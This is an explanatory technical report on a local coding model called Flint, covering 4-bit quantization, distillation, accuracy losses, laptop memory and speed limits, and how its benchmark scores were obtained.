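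Developers are wary of rounding the output layer because no later layer can make up for its errors. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small error can change which one the model picks.

Developers therefore commonly store this layer at higher precision than the rest. NVIDIA kept it at 16 bits in Nemotron 3 Ultra. The model card for *Muse Glimmer*, a 30-billion-parameter model, lists it among the more sensitive parts, which the developer's recipe stores at 8 bits.

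In most models this precaution costs very little. A dense model of 40 billion parameters reads about 22 GB of 4-bit weights per token, so an output layer of Flint's size would account for less than 3% of the total even at 16 bits. But Flint reads far fewer weights, and the same layer makes up about 12% of its active parameters. Its precision then makes a large difference to the amount of data the processor has to fetch:

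| Output layer stored at | Output layer (GB per token) | Other active weights at 4.5 bits (GB per token) | Total (GB per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.61 | 1.24 | 1.85 |
| 8 bits | 0.31 | 1.24 | 1.55 |
| 4.5 bits | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

At 16 bits, the output layer would account for a third of the data read for each token. Compressing it to 4.5 bits cuts the total by 24%, which could speed up decoding by at most about 30% when the context contains little text. Compressing it to 8 bits would give most of that gain with less risk to accuracy. Going from 8 bits to 4.5 reduces the data read by only about another 9%.

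Recursive fairly describes storing the output layer at 4 bits as "against common practice", but it was not the first to do so. In August 2026, two months before Flint's release, NVIDIA described how it had compressed Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with about 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. All five recipes it focused on used a 4-bit output layer. NVIDIA's larger Ultra model would gain much less from this change because it has 55 billion active parameters.

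### Training the compressed model to copy the original

Flint went through a further stage of training to recover some of the accuracy lost to rounding its weights. Rounding the weights without further training is called post-training quantization.

The usual way to do this is quantization-aware training. The software keeps a high-precision copy of each weight but runs the model with rounded weights. It measures how badly the rounded model predicts the next token in a set of training texts, adjusts the high-precision copies to reduce that error, and rounds again. Over many steps, this produces 4-bit values that work well together, which may not be those nearest to the original weights.

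Quantization-aware distillation keeps this procedure but changes the target. The original 16-bit model serves as a "teacher", and the 4-bit "student" learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Xin and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y)), summed over all tokens y in the vocabulary

Here *p(y)* is the probability the teacher gives to token *y*, and *q(y)* is the student's. If the two are equal for every token, *D* is zero.

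For example, suppose that at some point in a Python function the teacher gives `return` a probability of 70%, `raise` 20% and `continue` 10%. After rounding, the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, so *D* is 0.027. If the training text has `return` at this point, ordinary quantization-aware training might push the student towards 90%, 5% and 5%. Its error on the text would fall from 0.51 to 0.11, but *D* would rise to 0.17 because its predictions would be further from the teacher's.

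Xin and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model with 49 billion parameters. After ordinary quantization-aware training, its error on held-out text was 0.408, the same as the 16-bit model's, but its divergence from the 16-bit model was 0.311. After distillation, the error was slightly higher, at 0.416, but the divergence was only 0.004.

Xin and colleagues also tested Nemotron 3 Nano, an MoE model of about Flint's size, on the scientific programming benchmark SciCode. The 16-bit model scored 33.0, and simple rounding reduced that to 30.5. Ordinary quantization-aware training lowered the score further, to 25.8, while distillation raised it to 32.3. This is probably because Nemotron 3 Nano had learned many of its skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and further training on older example texts can undo some of that learning.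 Quantization-aware training and distillation did about equally well on a model with a simpler training history.

For Flint's variant of distillation, Recursive first selected a "coreset", a small set of examples meant to stand in for a much larger one. The 4-bit model generated its responses in advance, then trained on them with the 16-bit model as teacher. Training on the student's own responses means the teacher's corrections apply to the kinds of text the student actually produces, including its mistakes. Generating them in advance avoids having to produce new ones throughout training, but they become less representative of the student's output as it changes.

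Xin and colleagues found evidence that a small, selective set of training examples can be enough. They distilled a 7-billion-parameter maths and code model using only code examples, and its scores on two maths competitions were within a point of its scores when they used both kinds of data. Responses generated by the 16-bit model also worked about as well as the original training examples. Keeping only the correct responses didn't help, which makes sense if the student is learning the teacher's probabilities rather than the answers.

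Recursive reports that its distillation stage "nearly halved" the number of training steps compared with its quantization-aware training baseline. The saving in computation is probably smaller, because a training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model, and distillation also runs the teacher, which adds about another third. Half as many steps would need about two-thirds of the computation, plus the computation used to generate the responses. Recursive also doesn't say whether the two methods reached the same accuracy.

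Recursive has not published Flint's scores after rounding but before distillation, so it is hard to say how much the extra training helped. NVIDIA's results with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning suggest that the benefit depends on how aggressive the compression is. With an aggressive recipe on an early version, simple rounding kept 96.3% of the 16-bit model's scores (the median across benchmarks), and 200 steps of distillation raised this to 99.7%. With the more cautious recipe used for the final version, the model kept 99.2% after simple rounding and 99.0% after distillation. Flint's compression is closer to the aggressive recipe, so distillation probably helped.

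### Two tests of the accuracy lost

Recursive has published two comparisons of Flint at 16 and 4 bits, one at launch and one on the model card for Flint 1.1. The second, as summarised by Local Model Watch, covers both versions and averages the share of tasks solved under six harness configurations, with 200 tasks in each and one attempt per task.

| Test | Version | 16-bit | 4-bit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
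| Launch benchmarks | 1.0 | not stated | not stated | within 0.7 points |
| Six harness configurations | 1.0 | 81.6% | 78.2% | 3.4 points |
| Six harness configurations | 1.1 | 92.0% | 90.8% | 1.2 points |

For Flint 1.0, the loss in the second test is about five times the limit given at launch. One possible reason is that three of the six benchmarks in the launch post's overview ask for a single response, while an agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a rounding error at any step could make it fail. If rounding added a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it would cause about 5% of 50-step tasks to fail. The phrase "within 0.7 points" may also refer to an average. A loss of 1.4 points on the three agentic benchmarks and none on the other three would average 0.7.

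Another possible reason is that the two tests used different 4-bit weights. The launch figure is for the final NVFP4 model, after distillation. The later test simulated NVFP4, and Local Model Watch's summary doesn't mention whether the simulated weights had gone through distillation. If Recursive just rounded the 16-bit weights for that test, the result would be weak evidence about the 4-bit model it released in October.

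The harnesses may also have contributed. Flint 1.0 was less reliable than 1.1 across different harnesses, and a small change can make a model fail if it is already close to failing. The second test gives some support for this. Rounding raised the failure rate of Flint 1.0 from 18.4% to 21.8%, and that of Flint 1.1 from 8.0% to 9.2%. The relative increases are similar, at 18% and 15%, so Flint 1.1 may lose fewer points mainly because it fails less often to begin with.

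### Whether 1.2 points is more than chance

The 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Flint 1.1 each made 1,200 attempts, and the 4-bit version solved about 14 fewer tasks. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.920 × 0.080 / 1,200 + 0.908 × 0.092 / 1,200) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points

The loss is only about one standard error. If rounding had no effect, nearly three in ten such tests would still show a gap at least this large in either direction. The 95% range runs from a gain of 1.0 points to a loss of 3.4. For Flint 1.0, the loss is about two standard errors of 1.6 points each, so a real loss is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

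By the same calculation, Flint 1.1 may not tolerate compression better than 1.0. Their losses differ by 2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.0.

Task-by-task results would make it easier to tell whether the 4-bit version of Flint 1.1 is really worse than the 16-bit version, because both attempted the same tasks. If their outcomes differed on only 30 of the 1,200 attempts, with 22 losses and 8 gains for the 4-bit version, that would be fairly strong evidence of a real loss. If they differed on 150 attempts, with 82 losses and 68 gains, the evidence would be weak. The second case may be closer to the truth, since Flint picks tokens partly at random and can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same weights. However, if all six configurations used the same 200 tasks, the test covers a narrower range of work than 1,200 attempts would suggest.

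NVIDIA's figures for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning show how unstable such comparisons can be. The company published one set of scores in its August post and another on the model card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B*:

| Benchmark | August post, 16-bit | August post, 4-bit | Model card, 16-bit | Model card, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 37.1 | 38.1 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
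| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 24.4 | 25.8 | 24.6 | 23.5 |

On two of these three coding benchmarks, the 4-bit model scores higher than the 16-bit model in one set of results and lower in the other. Different test settings may explain part of this, but the two sets' 16-bit scores on SWE-bench Multilingual differ by 2.2 points, nearly twice the loss that Recursive reports for Flint 1.1. In its model card, *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4 W4A16*, FriendliAI warns against drawing conclusions from differences of one or two points, because a single changed token can alter the rest of a long agent session.

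The clearest warning sign in NVIDIA's results was on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, where the final Lightning model scored 52.4 at 16 bits, 50.0 after simple rounding and 48.5 after distillation. NVIDIA found that it had to train on sequences of about 522,000 tokens to preserve performance on long texts. Recursive hasn't said how long its training sequences were, and neither of its comparisons tests long sessions separately. Flint could therefore lose very little on short tasks but noticeably more once an agent has read 100,000 tokens of code.

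### What a simulation in BF16 leaves out

To simulate NVFP4, the software rounds every weight to a value the format can represent, stores the result as a 16-bit number, and runs the model as usual. This saves no memory but is a valid way to test the effect of rounding. AtomicChat's *Ling 3.0 flash NVFP4*, a model card for another compressed model, notes that a model treated this way is mathematically the same as one with compressed weights, as long as everything else stays at 16 bits.

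Activations, the numbers a model calculates as it runs, can also be rounded from 16 bits to four, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips have hardware for this. A forum post, *Update for NVFP4 Model conversion to use W4A16 instead of W4A4*, reports that rounding the activations as well made the KL divergence from the original model two to four times higher. The stored weights are the same either way, so two people could run the same file and get output of different quality. Some software also compresses the KV cache, which adds more error.

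The simulated result for Flint 1.1 is a reasonable guide to how the model performs in software that compresses only the weights, provided the software uses the same rounded weights. The result may be too optimistic for software that also rounds the activations.

### Why the results don't carry over to GGUF files

Many people will run Flint from a GGUF file instead. Neither of Recursive's accuracy tests covers the Q4_K_M file, the smallest that ggml-org published for Flint 1.1.

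Q4_K_M uses blocks of 32 weights with 16 evenly spaced values, and gives each block an offset as well as a scale. NVFP4's values are close together near zero and further apart away from it, so the two formats make different errors on the same weights. Any benefit from distillation is specific to NVFP4, because the student was trained to compensate for that format's errors. The automatic tool ggml-org used to convert the model to Q4_K_M does no such training.

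On the other hand, Q4_K_M stores the sensitive parts at higher precision. Local Model Watch reports that the Flint 1.1 file keeps the embeddings, attention and shared experts at 8 bits, and the output layer is probably at 8 bits too. With the routed experts at 4.5 bits and everything else at 8.5 (8 bits plus a share of the scales), the average is 4.70 bits per weight, almost exactly the 4.71 that Local Model Watch calculated from the file. The file could be either more accurate or less accurate than the NVFP4 model, depending on whether the extra precision makes up for the missing distillation.

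GGUF files can also hold NVFP4 weights. TNG Technology Consulting's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B-NVFP4-GGUF*, a version of NVIDIA's model, is one example. An NVFP4 GGUF file made from Recursive's distilled weights would be much closer to what Recursive tested at launch.

Anyone with enough memory for the 16-bit model can compare it with the four-bit version using a llama.cpp tool, which runs both on the same text and calculates the KL divergence between their predictions. This is a quick way to find a badly damaged file, but it doesn't show how many coding tasks the four-bit version will fail. To measure that, someone would have to run both versions several times on the same few hundred tasks, in the harness they intend to use.

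## Memory and speed on laptops, calculated and measured

Whether a laptop can run Flint depends mainly on its memory. Local Model Watch lists the Q4_K_M file of Flint 1.1 at 21.8 GB and the 8-bit file, Q8_0, at 39.4 GB. These figures must be in binary gigabytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger than ordinary ones. The site calculates 4.71 bits per weight for Q4_K_M, but a file of 21.8 ordinary gigabytes would have only 4.38. In ordinary gigabytes, Q4_K_M is 23.4 GB, Q8_0 is 42.3 GB and the full BF16 version is 79.6 GB. Flint 1.0's files should be the same size in the same formats.

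Computer memory comes in binary sizes, so a "24 GB" machine has 25.8 decimal gigabytes, of which 2.4 GB are left after loading the Q4_K_M file. Subtracting the file's binary size, 21.8 GiB, from 25.8 GB mixes the units and gives 4 GB, which is too high.

LM Studio, a desktop program for running local models, lists Flint's memory requirement as about 24 GB, which is little more than the size of the file. Local Model Watch's estimate for Q4_K_M is higher, at 26.1 GiB (about 28 GB), because it adds 20% to the file size for the KV cache and other overhead. This rule is crude because it allows 4.7 GB for Q4_K_M and 8.5 GB for Q8_0, although the cache is the same size with either file.

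An estimate is more accurate if it includes the cache for the planned session and perhaps 1 GB of working space. A session of 128k tokens (131,072) needs 3.8 GB of cache at 16 bits, so the total for Q4_K_M is about 28 GB, the same as Local Model Watch's estimate. At the full 262,144 tokens, the total is about 32 GB. Some programs, including llama.cpp, reserve the whole cache at the start, so users short of memory can save some by setting a lower context limit, even if most of their sessions are short.

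### Which machines have enough memory

On Macs and on laptops with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, which has to hold Flint as well as the operating system, the browser and the editor. A separate graphics card has its own memory, and Flint can use nearly all of it.

| Memory | Left after loading Q4_K_M | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
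| 24 GB, shared | 2.4 GB | Too little, because the system and other programs need more than this |
| 24 GB, graphics card | 2.4 GB | Short sessions |
| 32 GB, shared | 11.0 GB | Moderate sessions with few other programs open |
| 32 GB, graphics card | 11.0 GB | The full 262,144 tokens |
| 48 GB, shared | 28.1 GB | The full 262,144 tokens alongside normal work |
| 64 GB, shared | 45.3 GB | The same, or the 8-bit file instead |

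By default, macOS lets the graphics processor use only about two-thirds of the memory on a 32 GB Mac, or 22.9 GB, so the Q4_K_M file is slightly too big until the user raises the limit. On larger Macs the share is about three-quarters, which gives a 48 GB Mac about 38.7 GB. That is plenty for the 4-bit file but too little for the 8-bit one.

A buyer also can't tell from the chip's name whether a laptop can run Flint. Recursive's best-known speed figure is for an "M4 Pro MacBook Pro", but Apple sold that laptop with either 24 GB or 48 GB of memory, and the 24 GB model can't reasonably run Flint. Six makers sell RTX Spark laptops with up to 128 GB, according to *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog. Those with 128 GB could hold even the BF16 version.

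Some programs, including llama.cpp, can work with a smaller graphics card by keeping the routed experts in the computer's main memory and everything else on the card. This suits an MoE model because the routed experts take up most of the space but account for only about a third of the weights read per token. A gaming laptop with a 12 GB card and 32 GB of main memory could run Flint this way, though more slowly.

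### The speed limit set by memory

Flint can't write a token until the processor has fetched the active weights, so the memory's bandwidth (the amount of data it can deliver per second) sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

The M4 Pro's memory delivers 273 GB per second. At 4.5 bits per weight, Flint reads 1.41 GB per token, so it can write at most 194 tokens per second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a 4-bit size of 15 GB for a dense model with 27 billion parameters. The processor has to read all 15 GB for every token, so the limit for that model is 18 tokens per second.

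The same calculation gives a much lower limit for Flint's Q4_K_M file. Although the file is almost the same size as the NVFP4 version, it keeps attention, the shared experts and probably the output layer at 8 bits. Those parts hold only about 5% of Flint's weights, but they run for every token and make up nearly two-thirds of what the processor reads.

| Model and format | Read per token | Limit on an M4 Pro (tokens per second) |
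|---|---|---|
| Flint, all weights at 4.5 bits | 1.41 GB | 194 |
| Flint, Q4_K_M | about 2.2 GB | about 124 |
| Flint, Q8_0 | 2.66 GB | 103 |
| Dense model, 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | 15 GB | 18 |

The limit for the Q4_K_M file is about 124 tokens per second, slightly below the speed Recursive reports on the same chip. A MacBook owner who gets 80 tokens per second with that file may therefore have nothing wrong with their setup.

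These limits assume an almost empty context. As a session grows, the processor must also read the KV cache for each new token, and at 128k tokens the cache is nearly three times as large as the active weights. The next table shows the effect on an M4 Pro, leaving out the sliding-window layers' tiny cache. The last column is a projection that assumes the software always reaches 68% of the limit, as Recursive's did at short contexts.

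| Tokens in context | Cache read per token | Limit (tokens per second) | At 68% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 GB | 194 | 131 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 GB | 161 | 109 |
| 32,768 | 0.94 GB | 116 | 79 |
| 131,072 | 3.76 GB | 53 | 36 |
| 262,144 | 7.52 GB | 31 | 21 |

Flint slows down as it writes a long answer because it has to read a growing cache. Recursive recommends allowing 32,768 tokens for hard problems, and generating that many would take about five and a half minutes, compared with about four at the short-context speed. Storing the cache at 8 bits would halve the extra reading but could reduce accuracy.

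### What Recursive measured

According to Recursive's launch post, Flint 1.0 runs "at short contexts" at over 125 tokens per second on the M4 Pro and over 150 on an RTX Spark with 64 GB. 杨 gives the exact results from Recursive's chart as 131.22 on an M4 Pro with 48 GB and 155.82 on the RTX Spark. Flint 1.1 should run at the same speeds.

The M4 Pro result is 68% of the calculated limit, which is high but believable. 杨 reports that Recursive provides separate compressed versions for Nvidia and Apple hardware, and the Apple version may not use exactly 4.5 bits per weight, so the percentage is slightly uncertain.

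How close Flint came to its speed limit on the RTX Spark depends on the machine's memory bandwidth. Some coverage gives 600 GB per second, but Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the chip, warns that this figure is not the memory bandwidth. NVIDIA lists 273 GB per second for the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer built on similar technology. If the RTX Spark's bandwidth is about the same, Flint reached 80% of its limit on that machine.

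Recursive doesn't define "short contexts", which matters because the limit on an M4 Pro falls by 17% as the context grows from empty to 10,000 tokens. A coding agent can easily use that many on its instructions and the first few files.

Recursive's launch chart shows average speed over a 128k-token session, which is closer to how people use an agent. On an M4 Pro, Flint could average at most about 83 tokens per second if it wrote the whole session itself. In practice, much of a session is files and test output that the model reads, and the chart excludes the time this reading takes (prefill).

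Recursive says Flint is up to twice as fast as similar MoE models and more than five times as fast as dense models with 25 to 40 billion parameters. The second claim is plausible at short contexts, where Flint's limit of 194 tokens per second is almost 11 times the dense model's 18. The gap narrows over a 128k-token session because the cache adds proportionally more to the small amount of data Flint reads per token than to the dense model's 15 GB. If the dense model's cache were twice as large per token as Flint's, its average limit would be about 15 tokens per second, and Flint's average limit of 83 would still be between five and six times as high.

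The claim about MoE models depends mostly on compression and software, because Flint's smaller number of active parameters accounts for a gain of at most about 20%.

### rec and the Metal megakernel

Recursive released Flint with its own inference engine, rec, the program that loads the model's weights and runs it. Recursive optimised rec for Flint on three Apple chips, the M4 Pro, M5 Pro and M5 Max, whereas llama.cpp, another inference engine, supports hundreds of models on many kinds of hardware.

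Engines run kernels, which are small programs for the graphics processor. One kernel might multiply a token's list of numbers by a table of weights, and the next might normalise the result. Between kernels, the processor spends a few microseconds finishing one and setting up the next, and it reads no weights during that time.

Better kernels speed up a model more when it reads fewer weights per token. If an engine launches 15 kernels per layer and loses five microseconds at each, it loses 3.7 milliseconds per token over Flint's 49 layers. Reading Flint's active weights takes only 5.2 milliseconds on an M4 Pro, so the delays would cut the top speed from 194 to 113 tokens per second. A dense 27-billion-parameter model needs 55 milliseconds to read its weights, so the same delay would slow it by only about 6%.

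Cohere (2026), another AI developer, found that a typical engine leaves 61% of the memory bandwidth unused during decode and attributed most of this to such stalls. Its figure is for data-centre chips, but an equally efficient engine on an M4 Pro would run Flint at about 76 tokens per second.

A megakernel removes most of these gaps by combining many operations in one program. According to Recursive, the Eureka Machine used Apple's Metal programming system to write one for M4 and M5 chips that "fuses the entire decode forward pass". The processor then launches one kernel per token and can start fetching weights for the next operation before the current one has finished. The Eureka Machine also wrote separate kernels for multiplying by low-bit weights, running the experts, computing attention and reading the prompt. The low-bit kernels turn 4-bit values back into usable numbers as they arrive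 from memory, because writing out a full 16-bit copy first would waste the bandwidth that compression saved.

Megakernels are hard to write well. In *Writing A Megakernel For LLM Decode*, emre570 describes building one by hand for a 28-layer speech model on an Nvidia RTX 5080. It cut kernel launches per token from about 466 to one and took 3.49 milliseconds per token, about seven times faster than the widely used engine vLLM in its "eager" mode, which launches operations one by one. emre570 still calls the performance outcome "mixed". Launching fewer kernels isn't enough if the single large one reads memory inefficiently.

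The speed of 131 tokens per second is specific to a particular combination of model, engine and chip. Flint will probably run more slowly in llama.cpp, Ollama or LM Studio, even with identical weights, because those programs use general kernels.

### Similar models on similar machines

The best-documented timings of Flint come from Recursive and Nvidia. Independent timings of other MoE models with about 3 billion active parameters give a rough check on the claim that Flint is up to twice as fast.

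*Qwen3-Coder 30B on a Surface Laptop Ultra* (Wiggers, 2026) timed short code replies in Ollama on Microsoft's RTX Spark laptop. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* gives a speed for Qwen 3.6 35B in NVFP4. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026) repeats Nvidia's own figures for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The model card *Ornith 1.0 35B nvfp4 mlx* reports a test on Apple's M5 Max, which has much more memory bandwidth than the M4 Pro.

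| Model | Machine | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint 1.0 | RTX Spark, 64 GB | 156 | Recursive |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | RTX Spark laptop | 90.9 | Wiggers |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | DGX Spark | 81 | noze |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | DGX Spark, 64 GB | 73.4 | EconoTimes |
| Flint 1.0 | M4 Pro, 48 GB | 131 | Recursive |
| Ornith 1.0 35B | M5 Max | 94.6 | *Ornith 1.0 35B nvfp4 mlx* |

On the Spark machines, Flint is 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the others, so "up to twice" seems a fair description of the speed a user would get. It is a less fair comparison of the models themselves, because only Flint ran on kernels written specially for it. Recursive doesn't say in its post which engine it used for the rival models in its chart.

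The Ornith result suggests that Flint's rivals may have a lot of room to improve. Ornith's 4-bit version was only 1.5 times as fast as its 16-bit version. If the developers compressed nearly all the active weights, the processor had about 70% less to read, which would have made a purely bandwidth-limited model more than three times as fast. Most of the running time was therefore probably spent on something other than reading weights. A Qwen or Ornith megakernel could close much of the gap with Flint, and an automated system like the Eureka Machine should in principle be able to write one.

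### Nvidia's 55% and 220 tokens per second

Nvidia has published two figures of its own for Flint 1.0. The first, which Constantin reports, is the 55% speedup from the Eureka Machine's code on RTX Spark machines. The second, from Nvidia's October conference in Berlin, is 220 tokens per second. It appears in HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA* (2026), a Hungarian news item on the conference's announcements, which doesn't give the machine or the test conditions.

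The 55% speedup from the new kernels agrees well with Recursive's measurement. If Flint runs at 156 tokens per second with the kernels, it ran at about 101 without them. That is faster than the other models in the table, as expected from its smaller active size. The kernels also account for most of Flint's twofold advantage, since their 55% gain and a 20% gain from fewer active parameters multiply to a 1.86-fold speedup.

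The speed of 220 tokens per second is harder to explain, because at 1.41 GB per token it would require 310 GB per second of bandwidth even with no waste. A machine with 273 or even 300 GB per second can't reach that speed by reading the weights once for each token.

Speculative decoding is one way past the limit. A small, fast "draft" model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. If three guesses are right, one reading of the weights produces at least three tokens. *Muse-Glimmer-30B-NVFP4A16 (calibrated)*, the model card of a compressed dense model, explains that bandwidth limits the number of passes per second, and speculation gets several tokens out of each pass. That model reads 16.85 GB per pass, which limits it to about 97 passes per second on a graphics card with a measured bandwidth of 1,633 GB per second. Its developer reports more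 than 97 tokens per second with speculation.

The gain is smaller for an MoE model because different tokens use different experts. To check four tokens at once, Flint would have to read up to 24 routed experts per layer instead of six, which would roughly double the data read per pass, from 1.41 GB to about 2.8 GB. Each pass would then have to yield almost three tokens on average to raise the speed from 156 to 220 tokens per second. That is hard but possible for code, because it has many predictable brackets and repeated names.

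Flint would need a 41% speed gain, and Nvidia has achieved larger gains on a comparable model. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's DSpark feature raised Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from 73.4 to 126.9 tokens per second on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and by a little under 50% on two more general tests. DSpark is probably a form of speculative decoding, since the speedup was largest on predictable text.

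The Hungarian report doesn't confirm this reading. Nvidia may instead have used a graphics card with faster memory, or added up the speeds of several requests running at once. A buyer of an RTX Spark laptop should plan on 156 at most, because Recursive specifies the machine for that figure and it fits the arithmetic.

### The wait before the first word

All of these speeds leave out prefill, which can take longer than writing the answer. In *Nine coding harnesses vs. your laptop*, nasutton warns that someone who has looked up a model's tokens per second may still wait "for minutes before seeing any response", because most harnesses are designed for models running in a data centre. nasutton is developing a harness for local models and so may have an interest in making this complaint, but it follows from how prefill works.

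Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic speed. According to figures from EXO, a group that runs models across several computers, cited by the software developer Simon Willison, the DGX Spark performs 100 trillion operations per second and Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop chip, performs 26 trillion. The Spark is therefore better at reading prompts, but the M3 Ultra is better at writing answers because it has three times the memory bandwidth. The M4 Pro has at most a quarter as many graphics cores as the M3 Ultra, so it probably performs about 8 trillion operations per second.

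Flint's published design implies that reading a 10,000-token prompt takes about 58 trillion operations. At the chips' full speed, that takes at least seven seconds on an M4 Pro and under one second on a DGX Spark. A 100,000-token prompt takes about 1,600 trillion operations, nearly 28 times as many, because the 14 full-attention layers compare every token with all the earlier ones. At full speed, that takes over three minutes on the M4 Pro and 16 seconds on the DGX Spark. Real software runs below full speed and could easily take twice as long.

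If an agent on the M4 Pro starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and source files, and Flint replies with 500 tokens, reading takes at least 17 seconds and writing takes about five. The headline figure of 131 tokens per second covers only the writing.

Later rounds are usually quicker because the engine keeps the KV cache and reads only the new text. But if the harness changes earlier text, for example by updating the current time near the top of its instructions or shortening old messages to save space, the engine has to reread everything after the change. Flint's sliding-window layers make this slightly worse because they discard keys and values after 513 tokens, so the engine can't go back to an earlier point in the session unless it saved a copy of the cache there.

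Four-bit weights speed up prefill less than decode, because the processor fetches each weight once for a whole batch of tokens. A contributor to *North Mini Code in NVFP4*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, argues that any 4-bit format speeds up decode about equally, and that NVFP4's real advantage may be faster prefill on Nvidia chips built for it. The engine can use that hardware fully only if it also rounds the activations to four bits, which can reduce accuracy. Recursive's launch post mentions a special kernel for processing prompts but gives no prefill speed for either machine.

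### Heat and battery

Laptops slow down when they get hot. According to the Ornith model card, testing an Apple chip straight after other work can understate its speed by 20 to 30%, so its developers let the graphics processor rest for 60 seconds after each run. These pauses make sense for comparing models, but a coding agent may keep the chip busy for an hour. If Recursive measured Flint on a cool machine, its speed could fall from 131 tokens per second to between 92 and 105 in a long session, not counting any slowdown from the growing cache.

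The RTX Spark chip draws up to about 80 watts, according to an Nvidia figure reported by Digital Applied. Laptop batteries rarely hold more than 100 watt-hours, because airlines restrict larger ones. At full power, a charge would therefore last at most 75 minutes, and less with the screen on. The chip may well draw less power during Flint's decode, when it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Many laptops also lower their power limit when unplugged, which makes the battery last longer but slows the chip.

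The user will often want to do other work while the agent runs. Rastogi writes that Nvidia is adding controls for dividing the graphics processor between the program in use and agents in the background. Flint slows down when a video call or a game takes a share of the graphics processor or uses memory bandwidth.

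## Recursive's coding benchmark scores and the rival models

Recursive tested Flint 1.0 on six benchmarks, four for programming and two for following instructions. In the launch post, Recursive claims that Flint leads all MoE models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on agentic coding and "rivals" dense models with 25 to 40 billion.

Flint 1.0's most striking score is the 89.7% that 杨 reports on SWE-bench Pro v2, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. *SWE-bench Pro*, a guide by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, lists Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest closed models, at 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro. The two scores almost certainly come from different versions of the test, and a high score is much easier to get on the newer one, so the similar scores don't show that Flint is as good as Opus.

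### What each test asks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. For each task, the model gets a real bug report and the code from before the fix. It edits the code through a harness, and the testers then run the project's own tests. The model solves the task if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the ones that passed before still do. Morph gives a median of four changed lines per fix, and 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two.

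SWE-bench Pro tasks require larger changes, with the average solution changing 107 lines across four files. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) of the data company Scale AI introduced the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro*, and the best model they tested solved 23.3% of the tasks. The full set has 1,865 tasks in four programming languages, but only 731 are public. The top score on the public tasks rose to 80.3% within eight months, according to The Decoder. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the tasks were broken, many because the tests checked for details that the task description never mentioned.

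Scale released SWE-bench Pro v2 on 22 September 2026, with 642 tasks from 11 projects. According to Morph, Scale reports that the reference solutions pass every task. The model has to work offline, and the software grades its changes in a fresh copy of the environment so that nothing else it did during the session can affect the result.

Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks, such as compiling an old program or repairing a misconfigured server. The repository *TB2 evaluation progress* (2026) contains the 89 tasks of version 2.0, each with instructions, tests and a container (an isolated environment with the necessary files and programs). Recursive used version 2.1, a revision of that set.

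LiveCodeBench v6 consists of problems from programming contests. The model reads each problem and writes one complete program, which has to give the right output on hidden test cases. It has no existing files to explore or tools to call, so the test measures problem-solving more than the ability to work in a large codebase. The benchmark's makers keep adding recent problems so that models can't rely on remembered answers. This now offers little protection for v6, because its problems end in spring 2025, more than a year before Flint 1.1's knowledge cutoff of June 2026.

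IFEval and IFBench test whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. IFBench uses less familiar instructions, because many models already did very well on IFEval. Flint 1.1 scores 96.2% on IFEval, which is so close to the maximum that the test is of little use for comparing it with other good models.

### Recursive's settings

Recursive used the same sampling settings for Flint throughout. It set the temperature to 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. It limited the choice to 20 candidates per token and excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up 5% of the probability. Recursive ran each single-response task five times and each agentic task at least five times.

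Recursive used the mini-swe-agent harness for both versions of SWE-bench and Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench. Both harnesses are deliberately simple and give the model little more than a command line. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also uses Terminus 2, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that a uniform setup allows a fairer comparison than letting each developer use its own. Flint had no internet access on the SWE-bench tasks. It did on Terminal-Bench, but Recursive marked a task as failed if the model had looked up the solution, which is stricter than it needed to be.

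Flint had a generous time limit of up to five hours per task. At 131 tokens per second, its short-context speed on an M4 Pro, it could write about 2.4 million tokens in that time. Most tasks probably finished far sooner, but some of the solved ones may have taken longer than a laptop owner would wait. A plot of the score against the time allowed would be more useful to laptop owners than the single score.

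In its notes, Recursive describes the settings used "across all Flint evaluations" but doesn't say where the rivals' scores came from. SWE-bench Pro v2 was 29 days old when Flint came out, and several of the rivals were released well before the benchmark, so Recursive probably ran at least those models itself. That would make the scores more consistent, provided that each rival was run with its recommended sampling settings and prompt format.

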